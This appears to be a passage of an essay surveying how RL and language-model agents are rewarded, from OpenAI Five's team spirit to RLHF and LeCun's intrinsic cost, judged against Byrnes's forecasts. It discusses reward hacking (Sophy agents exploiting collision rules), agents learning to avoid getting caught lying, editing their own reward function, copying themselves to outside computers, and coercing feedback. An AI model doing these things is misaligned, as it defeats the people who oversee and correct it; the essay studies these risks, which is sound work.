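AdA had no curiosity reward, and its developers dropped the shaping rewards that earlier work had used in early generations. It started by imitating a smaller teacher, but the teacher had learned from scratch with the same goal-based reward. AdA still tried combinations of objects in its first trials and settled on an efficient routine later. This fits Gwern's argument that an agent can learn to be curious. AdA's tasks contained discoverable facts, it could remember what it found, and the episode lasted long enough for that knowledge to help it get more reward.

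### A language model's idea of interesting

A system that selects tasks by learning progress or regret can spend a long time on trivial variations. For example, an agent that has learned to collect three logs may still have something to learn about collecting four, then five.

In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues proposed OMNI, which uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting given what the agent can already do. The agent then practises tasks that are interesting and learnable. Language models can do this because people write a great deal about what they find interesting or boring. In the researchers' tests, OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

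OMNI-EPIC, a later version, has the language model write the code for each new environment, including the reward function. For example, the model might invent an obstacle course and reward the agent for crossing it quickly without touching anything red. The developers no longer write each task's reward function, although they still write the language model's instructions. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also generates training environments as code and reports better results on a difficult benchmark using openly available models.

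OMNI would have some of the same effect as Byrnes's proposed drive to attend to human activity, but it acts from outside the agent. Human taste influences which tasks the agent encounters, but the agent gets no reward from a person's company or approval. An agent that learned to cross an obstacle course from OMNI would have no more reason to care about people than one that learned on a course from POET.

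### SIMA 2: Gemini sets the task and scores the attempt

SIMA 2 goes further by using a language model to judge the results. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model that plays through a keyboard and mouse. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent first learns from human play, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks that a program can check or for correctly answering questions about the game. Some tasks have additional rewards meant to make the agent better at following instructions and easier to control, but the paper's main text doesn't specify them.

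In games without such checks, one Gemini model uses the current scene to propose a task that should be achievable, such as gathering berries. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this experience can also help train the next version of the agent.

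The score depends on whether the agent completes the task and avoids unnecessary actions. An agent that walks straight to a rain collector should therefore score higher than one that looks around the village on the way. If anything, this discourages curiosity within a task. Variety comes instead from the model that proposes tasks, which can use earlier results to focus on weak skills. The researchers say it could also favour tasks that are interesting or likely to produce learning progress.

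People also influence the score, because the researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the results agreed with human judgements about which of two attempts followed the task instruction more successfully. Since people were judging success at the task, the score still measures the task. It is closer to Byrnes's example of a drive to do what a supervisor wants than to a desire for the supervisor's affection.

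The researchers tested this process in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks in a fixed set. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same Gemini model scored both the training and these results, so part of the gain could reflect behaviour that the model scores too highly. A second test, in which people instructed the improved agent to advance through the game, is more convincing. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2.

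The method also works in worlds that another model generates. Genie 3 produces an interactive scene from a description, but The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains that the simulation has no information about the agent's goals. The reward must therefore come from elsewhere. SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes, where Gemini scored tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a successor with sound and more advanced physics, which could make such practice more varied.

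In August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as Google DeepMind's general game player, in contrast to agents built to maximise a high score. Moufarek and Bolton's next project uses an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players trade, negotiate and fight. They want agents that can plan over months and handle cooperation and competition, but they don't say what those agents will be rewarded for.

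Some newer agents improve without a numerical reward. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents only to defeat the game's dragon. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and succeeded after 27 hours and 605 deaths. Like Voyager, they relied on a language model's existing knowledge, but they had no separate component to propose tasks. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a model similarly revises a game-playing program between attempts. The paper notes that training the model itself on a new game would usually require data and rewards for that game. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tests whether agents can manage without demonstrations or game-specific rewards by letting them explore a training game freely.

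### Can a model's scores be trusted?

When a model's score is used as the reward, the agent learns to maximise that score, including its errors. A common precaution is to ask the model for comparisons, which are often easier to make than absolute scores. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two reward models on a vision-language model's preferences. One scores the current scene, and the other compares it with the previous scene to judge whether the agent has made progress. In tests that included Minecraft, this combination consistently beat earlier rewards based on vision-language models.

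*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) measured what happens when a judge also decides whether a robot's latest training has helped. After each round, a statistical test compares the new policy with the old one on pairs of attempts and keeps or rejects the update. The test reached a decision in 6 of 15 rounds with a small vision-language model as judge, and in 8 with an exact check of success. In one round where the new policy's performance had fallen by 0.8, the test needed 120 pairs to reject the update using the model's verdicts and 11 using the exact check.

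The model never caused the system to keep a harmful update, but the system missed some improvements because the test ran out of attempts. This is encouraging for a cautious developer with time to spare, but less so for training like SIMA 2's, where the scores have to guide every round of practice.

### What a task generator can replace

Like a curiosity reward, a task generator can help an agent that would otherwise never find the task reward, by setting tasks closer to what the agent can already do. AdA's teacher learned this way from scratch, without human recordings, so it is better evidence than Dreamer 4 that agents don't need a curiosity reward. But XLand's designers had created a task space that includes very easy tasks, such as staying near a sphere that is already beside the player. Montezuma's Revenge has no such tasks, so somebody has to make an easier version, as Salimans and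 Chen did.

A generator can also provide some of the breadth that curiosity does. For example, it could prepare the cheetah from the Plan2Explore tests to run both forward and backward by assigning both tasks. But it can't produce kinds of tasks that its designers' formulas don't cover, and an agent gets no reward for discovering something useful for an unrelated task. A language model can generate a wider range of tasks, but only because it has learned from people. Even if a brain-like AGI started from scratch, its developers could use an existing language model to set its tasks.

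Estimating regret or filtering tasks by difficulty is harder outside a simulator. XLand can run the same task ten times and reset the world after each attempt. A robot can't retry a task with a vase it has broken, and a person who helps with one attempt will remember it during the next. A curiosity reward needs no resets, since the agent can calculate it from whatever happens next.

These systems partly match Byrnes's forecast. Their developers thought that a capable agent needs new and suitably difficult experiences, but most of them built that preference into the training process rather than the agent's reward. This would avoid the conflict Byrnes describes between an AGI's curiosity and its other goals, but it would also leave the agent dependent on whoever supplies the tasks. SIMA 2's training data includes stretches in which the agent does nothing, so that it learns to stay still once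 it has finished a task. A curious agent would use that time to explore, which its developers might or might not want.

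## Have leading agents been given social rewards?

Most of the agents described so far played alone or, as in XLand, had goals that only sometimes involved another player. Agents that play in teams, race against people or answer people's questions are a better test of whether developers leave out social rewards. Several of the best-known ones are rewarded for how well their teammates do or for what people think of them, mainly because the task or product required it.

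### OpenAI Five's team spirit

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero, try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esports game. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes, and the network learned by playing against itself.

A game takes about 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning says little about which decisions helped. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they also rewarded events that players generally consider good. A win is worth 5 to every hero on the team, each unit of gold is worth 0.006 to the hero who collects it, and dying costs a hero 1. They then blended each hero's own reward with the team's average:

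r_i = (1 − τ) × ρ_i + τ × ρ̄

Here ρ_i is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the average over all five heroes, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 called team spirit. Suppose one hero dies (−1) while distracting the opponents, and this lets a teammate collect 300 gold (+1.8). The other three heroes earn nothing, so the team's total is 0.8 and its average is 0.16.

| Team spirit | Hero who died | Hero who collected the gold | Each of the other three |
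|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.65 | 1.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The total reward is the same in every row, but the hero who dies gets a positive reward overall only if team spirit is above about 0.86. Below that, the hero would learn to avoid a sacrifice that helps the team.

The developers used team spirit to help the heroes learn to win, although it looks like altruism. They wanted full sharing in the end, because a team wins or loses together. But early in training, sharing makes the reward noisy, since a hero also earns reward for its teammates' good moves. The developers therefore started team spirit at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In a test of early training, completely selfish heroes improved fastest at first, but heroes with a team spirit of 0.3 or 0.5 soon overtook them. A second full training run matched the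 original agent's skill with team spirit at only 0.8.

Each hero also gains when its opponents do badly, because the reward function subtracts the opposing team's average reward. If a hero dies, its team's average falls by 0.2 and every hero on the other team gains 0.2. Both terms follow from the rules of the game, in which only one team can win.

Agents can learn some teamwork without these detailed rewards. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only the final result. The agents learned much more slowly but consistently beat a scripted opponent and coordinated their fights late in the game. OpenAI Five had no curiosity reward, but an entropy bonus and randomised starting conditions helped it explore.

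### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents trained in teams of two in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to bring the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, found that agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. They therefore let each agent earn reward for 13 kinds of event during the game:

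r = w(event)

Three of these events are a teammate capturing, picking up or returning a flag. The game's default scoring already gives 6 points for a player's own capture and 5 for a teammate's. The researchers let the weights evolve in a population of 30 agents instead of using these values. They periodically compared pairs of agents, and the weaker agent in each pair copied the stronger one's network and reward weights. Each copied weight then had a small chance of rising or falling by 20%.

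Evolution could strengthen or weaken a reward in this way, but it could not turn a positive weight into a negative one. The researchers had started every agent with positive weights on its teammate's successes and negative weights on its opponents' successes. Evolution therefore adjusted only how much a teammate's success counted, because the researchers had already made it rewarding.

The evolved weights improved teamwork. In a version of the game without opponents, two copies of an agent trained with the default points collected an average of 14 flags per match. With evolved rewards and no other change, they collected 23. The full agent, which also had a better memory, collected 37. In the ordinary game, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than pairs of human players.

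*Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a survey that found the agents more collaborative than the human participants. But the agents kept teamwork habits only while these helped them win. Midway through training, they learned to follow a teammate carrying the flag, and they later stopped.

### Gran Turismo Sophy's collision penalties

Sony AI's Gran Turismo Sophy races simulated cars against people. Human referees, called stewards, penalise drivers for unfair contact, and a penalised driver must slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. The rules of racing etiquette are vague, and stewards take context into account. Sophy received data from the game on whether it had touched another car, but not on whether it was to blame.

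Sophy's reward is a weighted sum of terms. It earns reward for progress along the track and for gaining ground on nearby cars, and loses reward for leaving the track or hitting a wall. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, added three penalties for collisions with other cars:

any collision = −1, whoever is to blame

rear-end collision = −(difference in velocity)²

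unsporting collision = −1, on one especially fast track

The rear-end penalty applies when Sophy hits a car in front, and it grows with the square of the difference in speed. The unsporting penalty applies to collisions that were probably Sophy's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

The developers took several attempts to arrive at this combination. MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic (2022) explain in *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* that they first penalised every collision, which made the agent brake too readily around other cars. To demonstrate the problem, they trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

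Sophy's developers next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused. They didn't have enough labelled examples to train a model to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with race stewards. Every version had loopholes, and the agents learned to hit other cars without a penalty. A week before Sophy's first public races in July 2021, test drivers warned that the stewards would disqualify these agents for poor sportsmanship.

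The final design closed the loopholes with a small penalty for any contact and discouraged the worst behaviour with larger, more selective penalties. The human drivers won the July event by 86 points to 70. They had one collision infraction and Sophy had two. Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. When Wurman and colleagues later removed parts of the collision penalties in an experiment, the agents became notably more aggressive, and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

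The same penalties could lead to timid or reckless driving, depending on the opponents used in training. MacAlpine and colleagues found that agents trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars, apparently because any close racing was likely to end in a collision. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they met stronger opponents.

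Sophy's penalties are a borderline case of social reward. They apply to contact with another driver, but the penalty for any collision is the same whether that driver carries on or spins into a wall. The penalties substitute for the stewards' judgement. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Scientific American that "in order to win, they have to be respectful of their opponents".

Sportsmanship has since become part of a commercial product. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that Sophy became a permanent feature of Gran Turismo 7 in 2023. For a new version in March 2025, the developers trained it to show more sportsmanship, so that players of all levels would enjoy the races. Players may stop choosing to race against a discourteous agent, so Sony has a commercial reason to train sportsmanship even if nobody disqualifies the agent.

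Adding such penalties may also be getting easier. Sony AI describes a 2025 system in which language models write a driving agent's reward function from a request such as "drive fast while staying on the track and avoiding collisions". The resulting agents are competitive with Sophy. This could save developers much of the coding, but they would still have to check whether the agent had learned to be courteous or had found a way to exploit the reward function.

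### Rewarding guilt and envy

Some researchers have added social rewards to study cooperation. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two games in which selfish agents do badly as a group. In both games, five agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing, so an agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents pick bare never recovers.

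The researchers took a model of fairness from behavioural economics and turned it into a reward:

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

r_i is what agent i just earned from apples and fines, N is the number of agents, and e is a running total of each agent's rewards that counts older rewards less. The sums run over all other agents. The first penalty, weighted by α, applies when others are ahead and is a crude model of envy. The second, weighted by β, applies when the agent itself is ahead and is a crude model of guilt.

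The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. A leader with the guilt term loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 at that step, while each of the others loses 5 × 8/4 = 10 if it has the envy term.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected far more apples than ordinary agents did. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because a cleaner river grows more apples for the others. Envy didn't help in this game.

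In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to protect the orchard. Agents could fine one another, and each fine took 50 reward from its target and 1 from the agent imposing it. The envious agent fined those who picked too much, and they learned to pick less. However, the group lost a large part of its reward to fines. Guilt had only a small effect in this game.

The timing of the penalties helps explain why they worked. Overpicking brings an immediate reward, while the damage to the orchard comes much later, so an ordinary agent has trouble connecting the two. The guilt and envy penalties apply as soon as rewards become unequal. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these penalties, the benefit disappeared.

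In simple two-player games, guilty agents gave away apples even when this left them with fewer. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained none. Copying human social drives can therefore make an agent spiteful as well as generous. Selfish agents could also exploit guilty ones unless most of the group was prone to guilt.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same two games but rewarded agents for affecting what others do:

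r = α × e + β × c

c = Σ KL(p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j))

In this formula, e is the reward from the game, c is the influence reward, and α and β are their weights. The first probability is how likely agent j is to take each action given what agent k just did. The second is that likelihood averaged over the other actions k could have taken. KL measures the difference between them, and the sum covers every other agent.

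Suppose agent j would normally turn left half the time, but does so 90% of the time after seeing k move. The influence reward is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If k's move makes no difference, the reward is zero. k gets the same influence reward whether turning left leads j to an apple or away from one, so the reward doesn't specifically encourage kindness.

Even so, the influence reward increased cooperation. In one Cleanup group, an agent with this reward moved only when it was pursuing an apple. Other agents learned to treat its movement as a sign of apples they couldn't see. This made them more successful and gave the first agent influence over them.

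In a second experiment, the agents could also send each other messages. Listeners earned reward only from the game, so they had no reason to respond to useless messages. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more from the game, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues warn that honesty may depend on repeated contact, since an agent that lies to a stranger has no future influence to lose.

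In a third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used these predictions to estimate its influence on them. These agents beat the previous best group scores of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, which inequity-averse agents had achieved. Unlike inequity-averse agents, they didn't need to know the other agents' rewards. This makes influence a more practical reward outside a laboratory, where agents often can't see each other's rewards.

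Neither kind of reward reappeared in DeepMind's later XLand and AdA agents, whose rewards depended only on their assigned goals. Two systems are a small sample, and their developers wanted agents that could handle many different tasks. A built-in penalty for being ahead would have interfered with XLand's competitive games.

### Reward from human approval

The largest use of social reward is in language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers show people pairs of its answers and ask which they prefer. They then train a second network, called a preference model, to give each answer a score r that fits these choices:

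P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human approval as a reward, helped turn a text predictor into a popular product. Sony AI traces RLHF to TAMER, a 2008 system by Brad Knox, then a doctoral student in Texas. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist and Knox's former supervisor, calls RLHF one of the main differences between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

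A model can also judge answers in place of people. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using written principles, and its choices help train the preference model. SIMA 2's Gemini judge also follows written instructions, but it scores task success rather than social behavior. Some rewards for language models have no social content, such as points for code that passes tests.

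Approval is a social reward because it depends on what people think of the agent's behaviour. It differs from sympathy, which responds to how another person is doing. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a mole, and the reassuring answer is wrong while the worrying one is right. If raters can't tell which is correct and prefer the reassuring one, training rewards the answer that leaves the person worse off. Better raters or written principles can correct this case, but the reward still comes from a judgement of the answer, not from the person's health.

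Approval also depends on outward behaviour, whereas human sympathy can respond to thoughts as well. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on outward behaviour "behaviorist". They worry him because a penalty for lying has the same effect as a penalty for getting caught, so he expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught.

He points to curiosity rewards as an exception, because they depend on what the agent has learned as well as on what it does. Developers already know how to compute a reward from an agent's internal predictions, at least when the quantity is as simple as prediction error. Recognising that an agent is thinking about a friend's suffering is much harder.

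The timing also differs, because a person's sympathy operates throughout life, while a language model typically receives reward only during training. It may still help users afterwards because training has changed its weights, but no reward then corrects its behaviour if it drifts.

Chatbot training is relevant to Byrnes's forecast about what developers would choose to reward, because it shows that companies will pay for large amounts of human judgement when customers want an agreeable product. This is true even if he is right that we can learn nothing from chatbots about how to make a brain-like AGI helpful.

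### Required by the task or added for its own sake?

Developers seem to have used these social rewards because they improved the result the developers wanted. OpenAI set team spirit low at first because more selfish heroes learned faster, then raised it because the team had to win together. In Capture the Flag, training kept a weight on a teammate's success only if agents with that weight won. Sophy's developers penalised collisions at first because stewards would otherwise have disqualified it, and later because players wanted enjoyable races. Developers reward language models for human approval because it makes the models they sell more useful and pleasant.

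The guilt and envy rewards come closest to social rewards added for their own sake. Hughes and colleagues wanted to understand how people manage to cooperate and to build agents with similar tendencies. Directly rewarding the group's total would have assumed the altruism they wanted to explain. The influence reward used by Jaques and colleagues is harder to classify, because it was a means to better coordination. As a next step, they suggest that agents could develop a form of empathy by simulating how their actions affect another agent's expected rewards.

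These cases count against a broad version of Byrnes's forecast, in which developers leave out social rewards. Developers under competitive pressure added them when teammates, referees or customers made them useful. The cases fit the narrower claim about kindness better, because the leading agents were rewarded for a teammate's success, clean driving or a good rating, and not for another's welfare as an end in itself. Developers would have had little commercial reason to reward concern for another's welfare if their agents could win, sell or finish their work without it.

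## What rewards do the people planning brain-like AGI propose?

Several well-known researchers have published plans for agents far more general than any game-playing agent, and most of the plans discuss reward. They are more direct evidence about brain-like AGI than game scores are, although including empathy in a plan is easier than programming it. The plans differ in how closely they follow the brain. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes names Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver as researchers who, like him, expect the field to return to agents that learn from reward.

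### LeCun's intrinsic cost

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketches a brain-inspired agent that plans with a world model. The agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, which amounts to the same thing with the sign reversed:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, the agent's immediate discomfort in state s. TC is the critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost of later states. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the intrinsic cost is hard-wired and training cannot change it. It therefore serves the same function as Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, while the critic resembles a learned value function.

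LeCun suggests a long list of drives for the fixed part. A robot's cost, or discomfort, might fall when it stands up, has a full battery, affects the world around it or meets a new situation. It might also fall when the robot interacts with people or perceives joy in those nearby, which LeCun hopes would motivate empathy. Damage, danger and breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour would raise the cost, and developers could add costs for the task at hand. The list includes curiosity and a task score, as Byrnes predicts, but also the social drives he expects developers to leave out.

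LeCun does not explain how to compute these social terms. Suppose a developer uses a camera and a program that scores smiles from 0 to 1. The robot could raise the score by helping people, but also by filling the room with photographs of smiling faces or by frightening people into smiling. The module would need to tell these cases apart to reward only the help.

The drives are also less fixed than they sound. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum:

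IC(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + …

A separate module, the configurator, adjusts the weights to suit the current task. Suppose that with both weights at 1, an upset owner adds 2 to a robot's total cost and a low battery adds 0.5. The robot attends to its owner. If the configurator cuts the weight on empathy to 0.1, the owner's distress adds only 0.2, and the robot goes to recharge instead. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to set the weights, so hard-wiring an empathy term does not guarantee that empathy will have much influence on the robot's behavior.

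Byrnes responded in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the architecture might lead to a kind and controllable AI, but only if somebody solves a hard problem centred on the intrinsic cost module. Making the module untrainable doesn't solve it, because an agent can interfere with its own drives in other ways. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people addicted to opioids who take naltrexone, a drug that blocks the reward from opioids. They are in effect editing their own reward function to match what they have learned to want. A capable robot with access to its own hardware might edit an empathy drive in the same way.

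LeCun has continued to argue for built-in drives. In August 2025, in a public reply to a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, he named submission to humans and empathy as two guardrails that developers should hard-wire, and compared such guardrails to animal instincts. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence* reported that he was raising about €500 million for the company. Its products should show whether he implements the empathy term from his position paper.

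### Rewards that measure the world

Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that rewarding an agent for human approval limits what it can discover. If an expert scores a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, the agent can't learn that a recipe the expert dislikes makes a delicious cake. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts, such as a person's report of how the cake tasted.

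People can still provide grounded rewards, but these rewards measure results instead of first impressions. In the example of a chatbot that gives false reassurance about a mole, a reward based on the person's later health would favour the correct answer.

Silver and Sutton list more than twenty possible signals, including profit, exam results, energy consumption, "likes", hunger, pleasure and pain. They think that maximising even one such signal in a complex world might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because it would require so many skills. But an agent with a single fixed reward would be hard to direct towards whatever a user wanted. They therefore propose that a neural network choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might be:

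r = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

The user's feedback then adjusts the network. If w₂ is too high, the agent may push the user to walk until they are exhausted. The user reports being unhappy, and the network shifts weight from steps to sleep. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels:

top level: choose w to maximise the user's feedback

lower level: choose actions to maximise the return from r

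They note that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's real objective and the combined signals as an intrinsic reward that the system builds to achieve that objective. On that reading, the top-level reward is social, since everything else in the design serves the user's satisfaction.

The proposal leaves developers to work out how the network would turn a sentence such as "help me learn Spanish" into a formula, what to do when users disagree, and how to stop the agent from influencing the feedback. It also has no curiosity reward. Silver and Sutton credit earlier research on curiosity with helping agents escape unproductive routines, and they expect new methods for exploring the real world but don't describe any.

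Silver and Sutton consider the adjustable reward a safety advantage. Their example is an agent told to maximise paperclips, a standard thought experiment about a harmless-sounding goal. The network could detect signs of human concern and change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. People similarly revise the targets they set each other when somebody games the system. Silver and Sutton concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

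Byrnes calls their analysis "cursory and flawed", though he credits them with having a proposal, which he says most researchers in the field lack. One of his objections is that an agent rewarded for human feedback could get it by force, for example by kidnapping the users' families.

His other main objection is that the reward function evaluates a plan only after the agent has carried it out, whereas the agent chooses between plans using its learned values. Trial and error can correct an exhausting exercise programme, because the user can complain and the agent can try something else. But if the plan is for the agent to copy itself to outside computers or rewrite its reward function, a lower reward afterwards comes too late.

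The disagreement is partly about whether a capable agent would make small, visible mistakes before large ones. Silver and Sutton point out that the physical world slows an agent down, since even a drug designed by AI needs lengthy trials. That delay could give people time to notice a problem in a laboratory or clinic, but it would help much less against an agent that only needed to copy software.

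### Sutton's OaK and Silver's superlearner

Sutton set out his own design in a talk that the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute published as *The OaK Architecture* (2025). An OaK agent has a world model, never stops learning, and invents its own subtasks. It first constructs a feature, a number that summarises some aspect of its experience, and then poses a subtask based on that feature. A robot with a feature for the sound of a rattle, for example, might practise producing the sound. The agent then learns a model of what the new skill does, so that it can use the skill in longer plans.

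These subtasks could partly replace a curiosity reward, because the agent practises things that nobody assigned. Wayfarer, the Atari agent that trains skills to raise or lower features of a game, does something similar. The main reward is separate from these subtasks. Sutton holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the sum of a single number over time, and OaK is a general method for doing that. A developer could reward kindness or profit without changing the rest of the design.

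Sutton is now trying to build the agent. He founded a company, Oak Lab, in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview by two of the investment firm's partners, Sutton calls having a goal a central part of intelligence. The founders explain how the agent would keep learning without losing old knowledge, but they never say what its reward would be. Each weight in the network would have its own learning speed, and the algorithm would keep adding new random units.

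This omission is weak evidence about their plans, because a podcast need not cover a full design. But it matches Byrnes's complaint that researchers spend far more effort on how to maximise a reward than on what the reward should be. *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's best-known essay, may also discourage developers from designing drives by hand, since it warns against building human knowledge into AI systems. However, that warning concerns knowledge an agent could learn for itself, and somebody would still have to choose the agent's reward.

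In the interview, Sutton gives other people's minds as an example of something no simulation could teach an agent. He says he has been talking to investors, so he cares what is going on in their minds. An agent could learn a great deal about people for similar reasons, and could then use that knowledge to help or manipulate them, depending on its goals.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a still more ambitious plan: to build what he calls a superlearner. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why Sequoia invested. The superlearner would learn everything from its own experience "in a world built to teach it", from basic movement to scientific discoveries, without pre-training on human data or imitating people. Fortune (2026) reports that Oh, who is in charge of reinforcement learning at the company, previously led that work on DeepMind's AlphaStar, which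 plays the strategy game StarCraft II.

This is close to the case for which Byrnes argues for a curiosity drive, because the agent would start out knowing nothing. Unlike Dreamer 4, it could not rely on human recordings. But if its world were built to teach it and provided tasks of suitable difficulty, as XLand does, the agent might not need a curiosity reward.

Starting without human data also makes the choice of reward more important. A language model picks up many human habits and values from text before it is trained with any reward. A superlearner would start without them, so any concern for people would have to come from its reward or its experience in its training world. Silver's paper with Sutton is the best available guide to the reward he might choose, but it describes assistants that serve users, and a superlearner in a simulated world might have no users.

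### Hawkins and the old brain

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the neuroscience company Numenta, comes closest to leaving out human drives on principle. His book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) distinguishes the neocortex, which learns a model of the world, from the older parts of the brain, which supply emotions and urges. He compares the learned model to a map, which people can use to wage war or deliver food but which has no goals of its own. He therefore expects a machine built like the neocortex to have no urge to dominate people unless its developers add one.

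The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, is building open-source software on these principles. Its system, Monty, learns the shapes of objects by moving sensors over them. It chooses some of these movements to identify the object. If the object could be either a mug or a bowl, Monty might move a sensor to where the mug's handle would be. This resembles seeking information gain, but Monty follows a rule for choosing movements rather than learning to maximise a reward.

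Byrnes makes the same criticism of Hawkins as of Silver, Sutton and LeCun. He agrees with Hawkins that the neocortex learns from scratch and that human urges come from older parts of the brain. But a machine that runs a company or designs a drug has to prefer some outcomes to others, so developers must replace the old brain with something. Leaving aggression out of that replacement doesn't make it safe, because an agent could still harm people who get in the way of its task. Leaving out the old brain also leaves out compassion, which Byrnes thinks comes from the same parts of the brain as aggression.

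### One score for preferences and information

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is unusual in building curiosity into the basic objective. Developers give the agent a probability for each outcome, with higher probabilities for outcomes it should prefer. The agent then scores each plan:

score = expected log-probability of the preferred outcomes + expected information gain

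More precisely, the first term averages the logarithm of the assigned probability over everything the plan might lead to. Suppose an agent wants food, and its developers assign a probability of 0.8 to finding some and 0.2 to finding none. A familiar box has food 60% of the time, and the agent has nothing left to learn about it, so its score is just the first term, 0.6 × ln 0.8 + 0.4 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.78. A new box is either always full or always empty, with equal chances. Its first term is lower, at −0.92, but opening it shows the agent whether it is full or empty, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The total is about −0.22, so the agent opens the new box.

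The developers control the weight on curiosity through the preferences rather than through a coefficient β. If they assign food a probability of 0.9999, the familiar box scores −3.68 and the new one −3.91, so the agent chooses the familiar box.

AXIOM, a 2025 agent from the company VERSES, applies this approach to simple video games. It favours plans with a high expected game reward and plans that would teach it more about what leads to reward. This is the combination of a task score and curiosity that Byrnes predicts, although AXIOM's developers derived it from a theory of the brain. The theory doesn't determine what else the agent should prefer. Developers could assign a high probability to people being well, but they would face LeCun's problem of how the agent would recognise when people are well.

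### Why penalising lies can teach an agent to hide them

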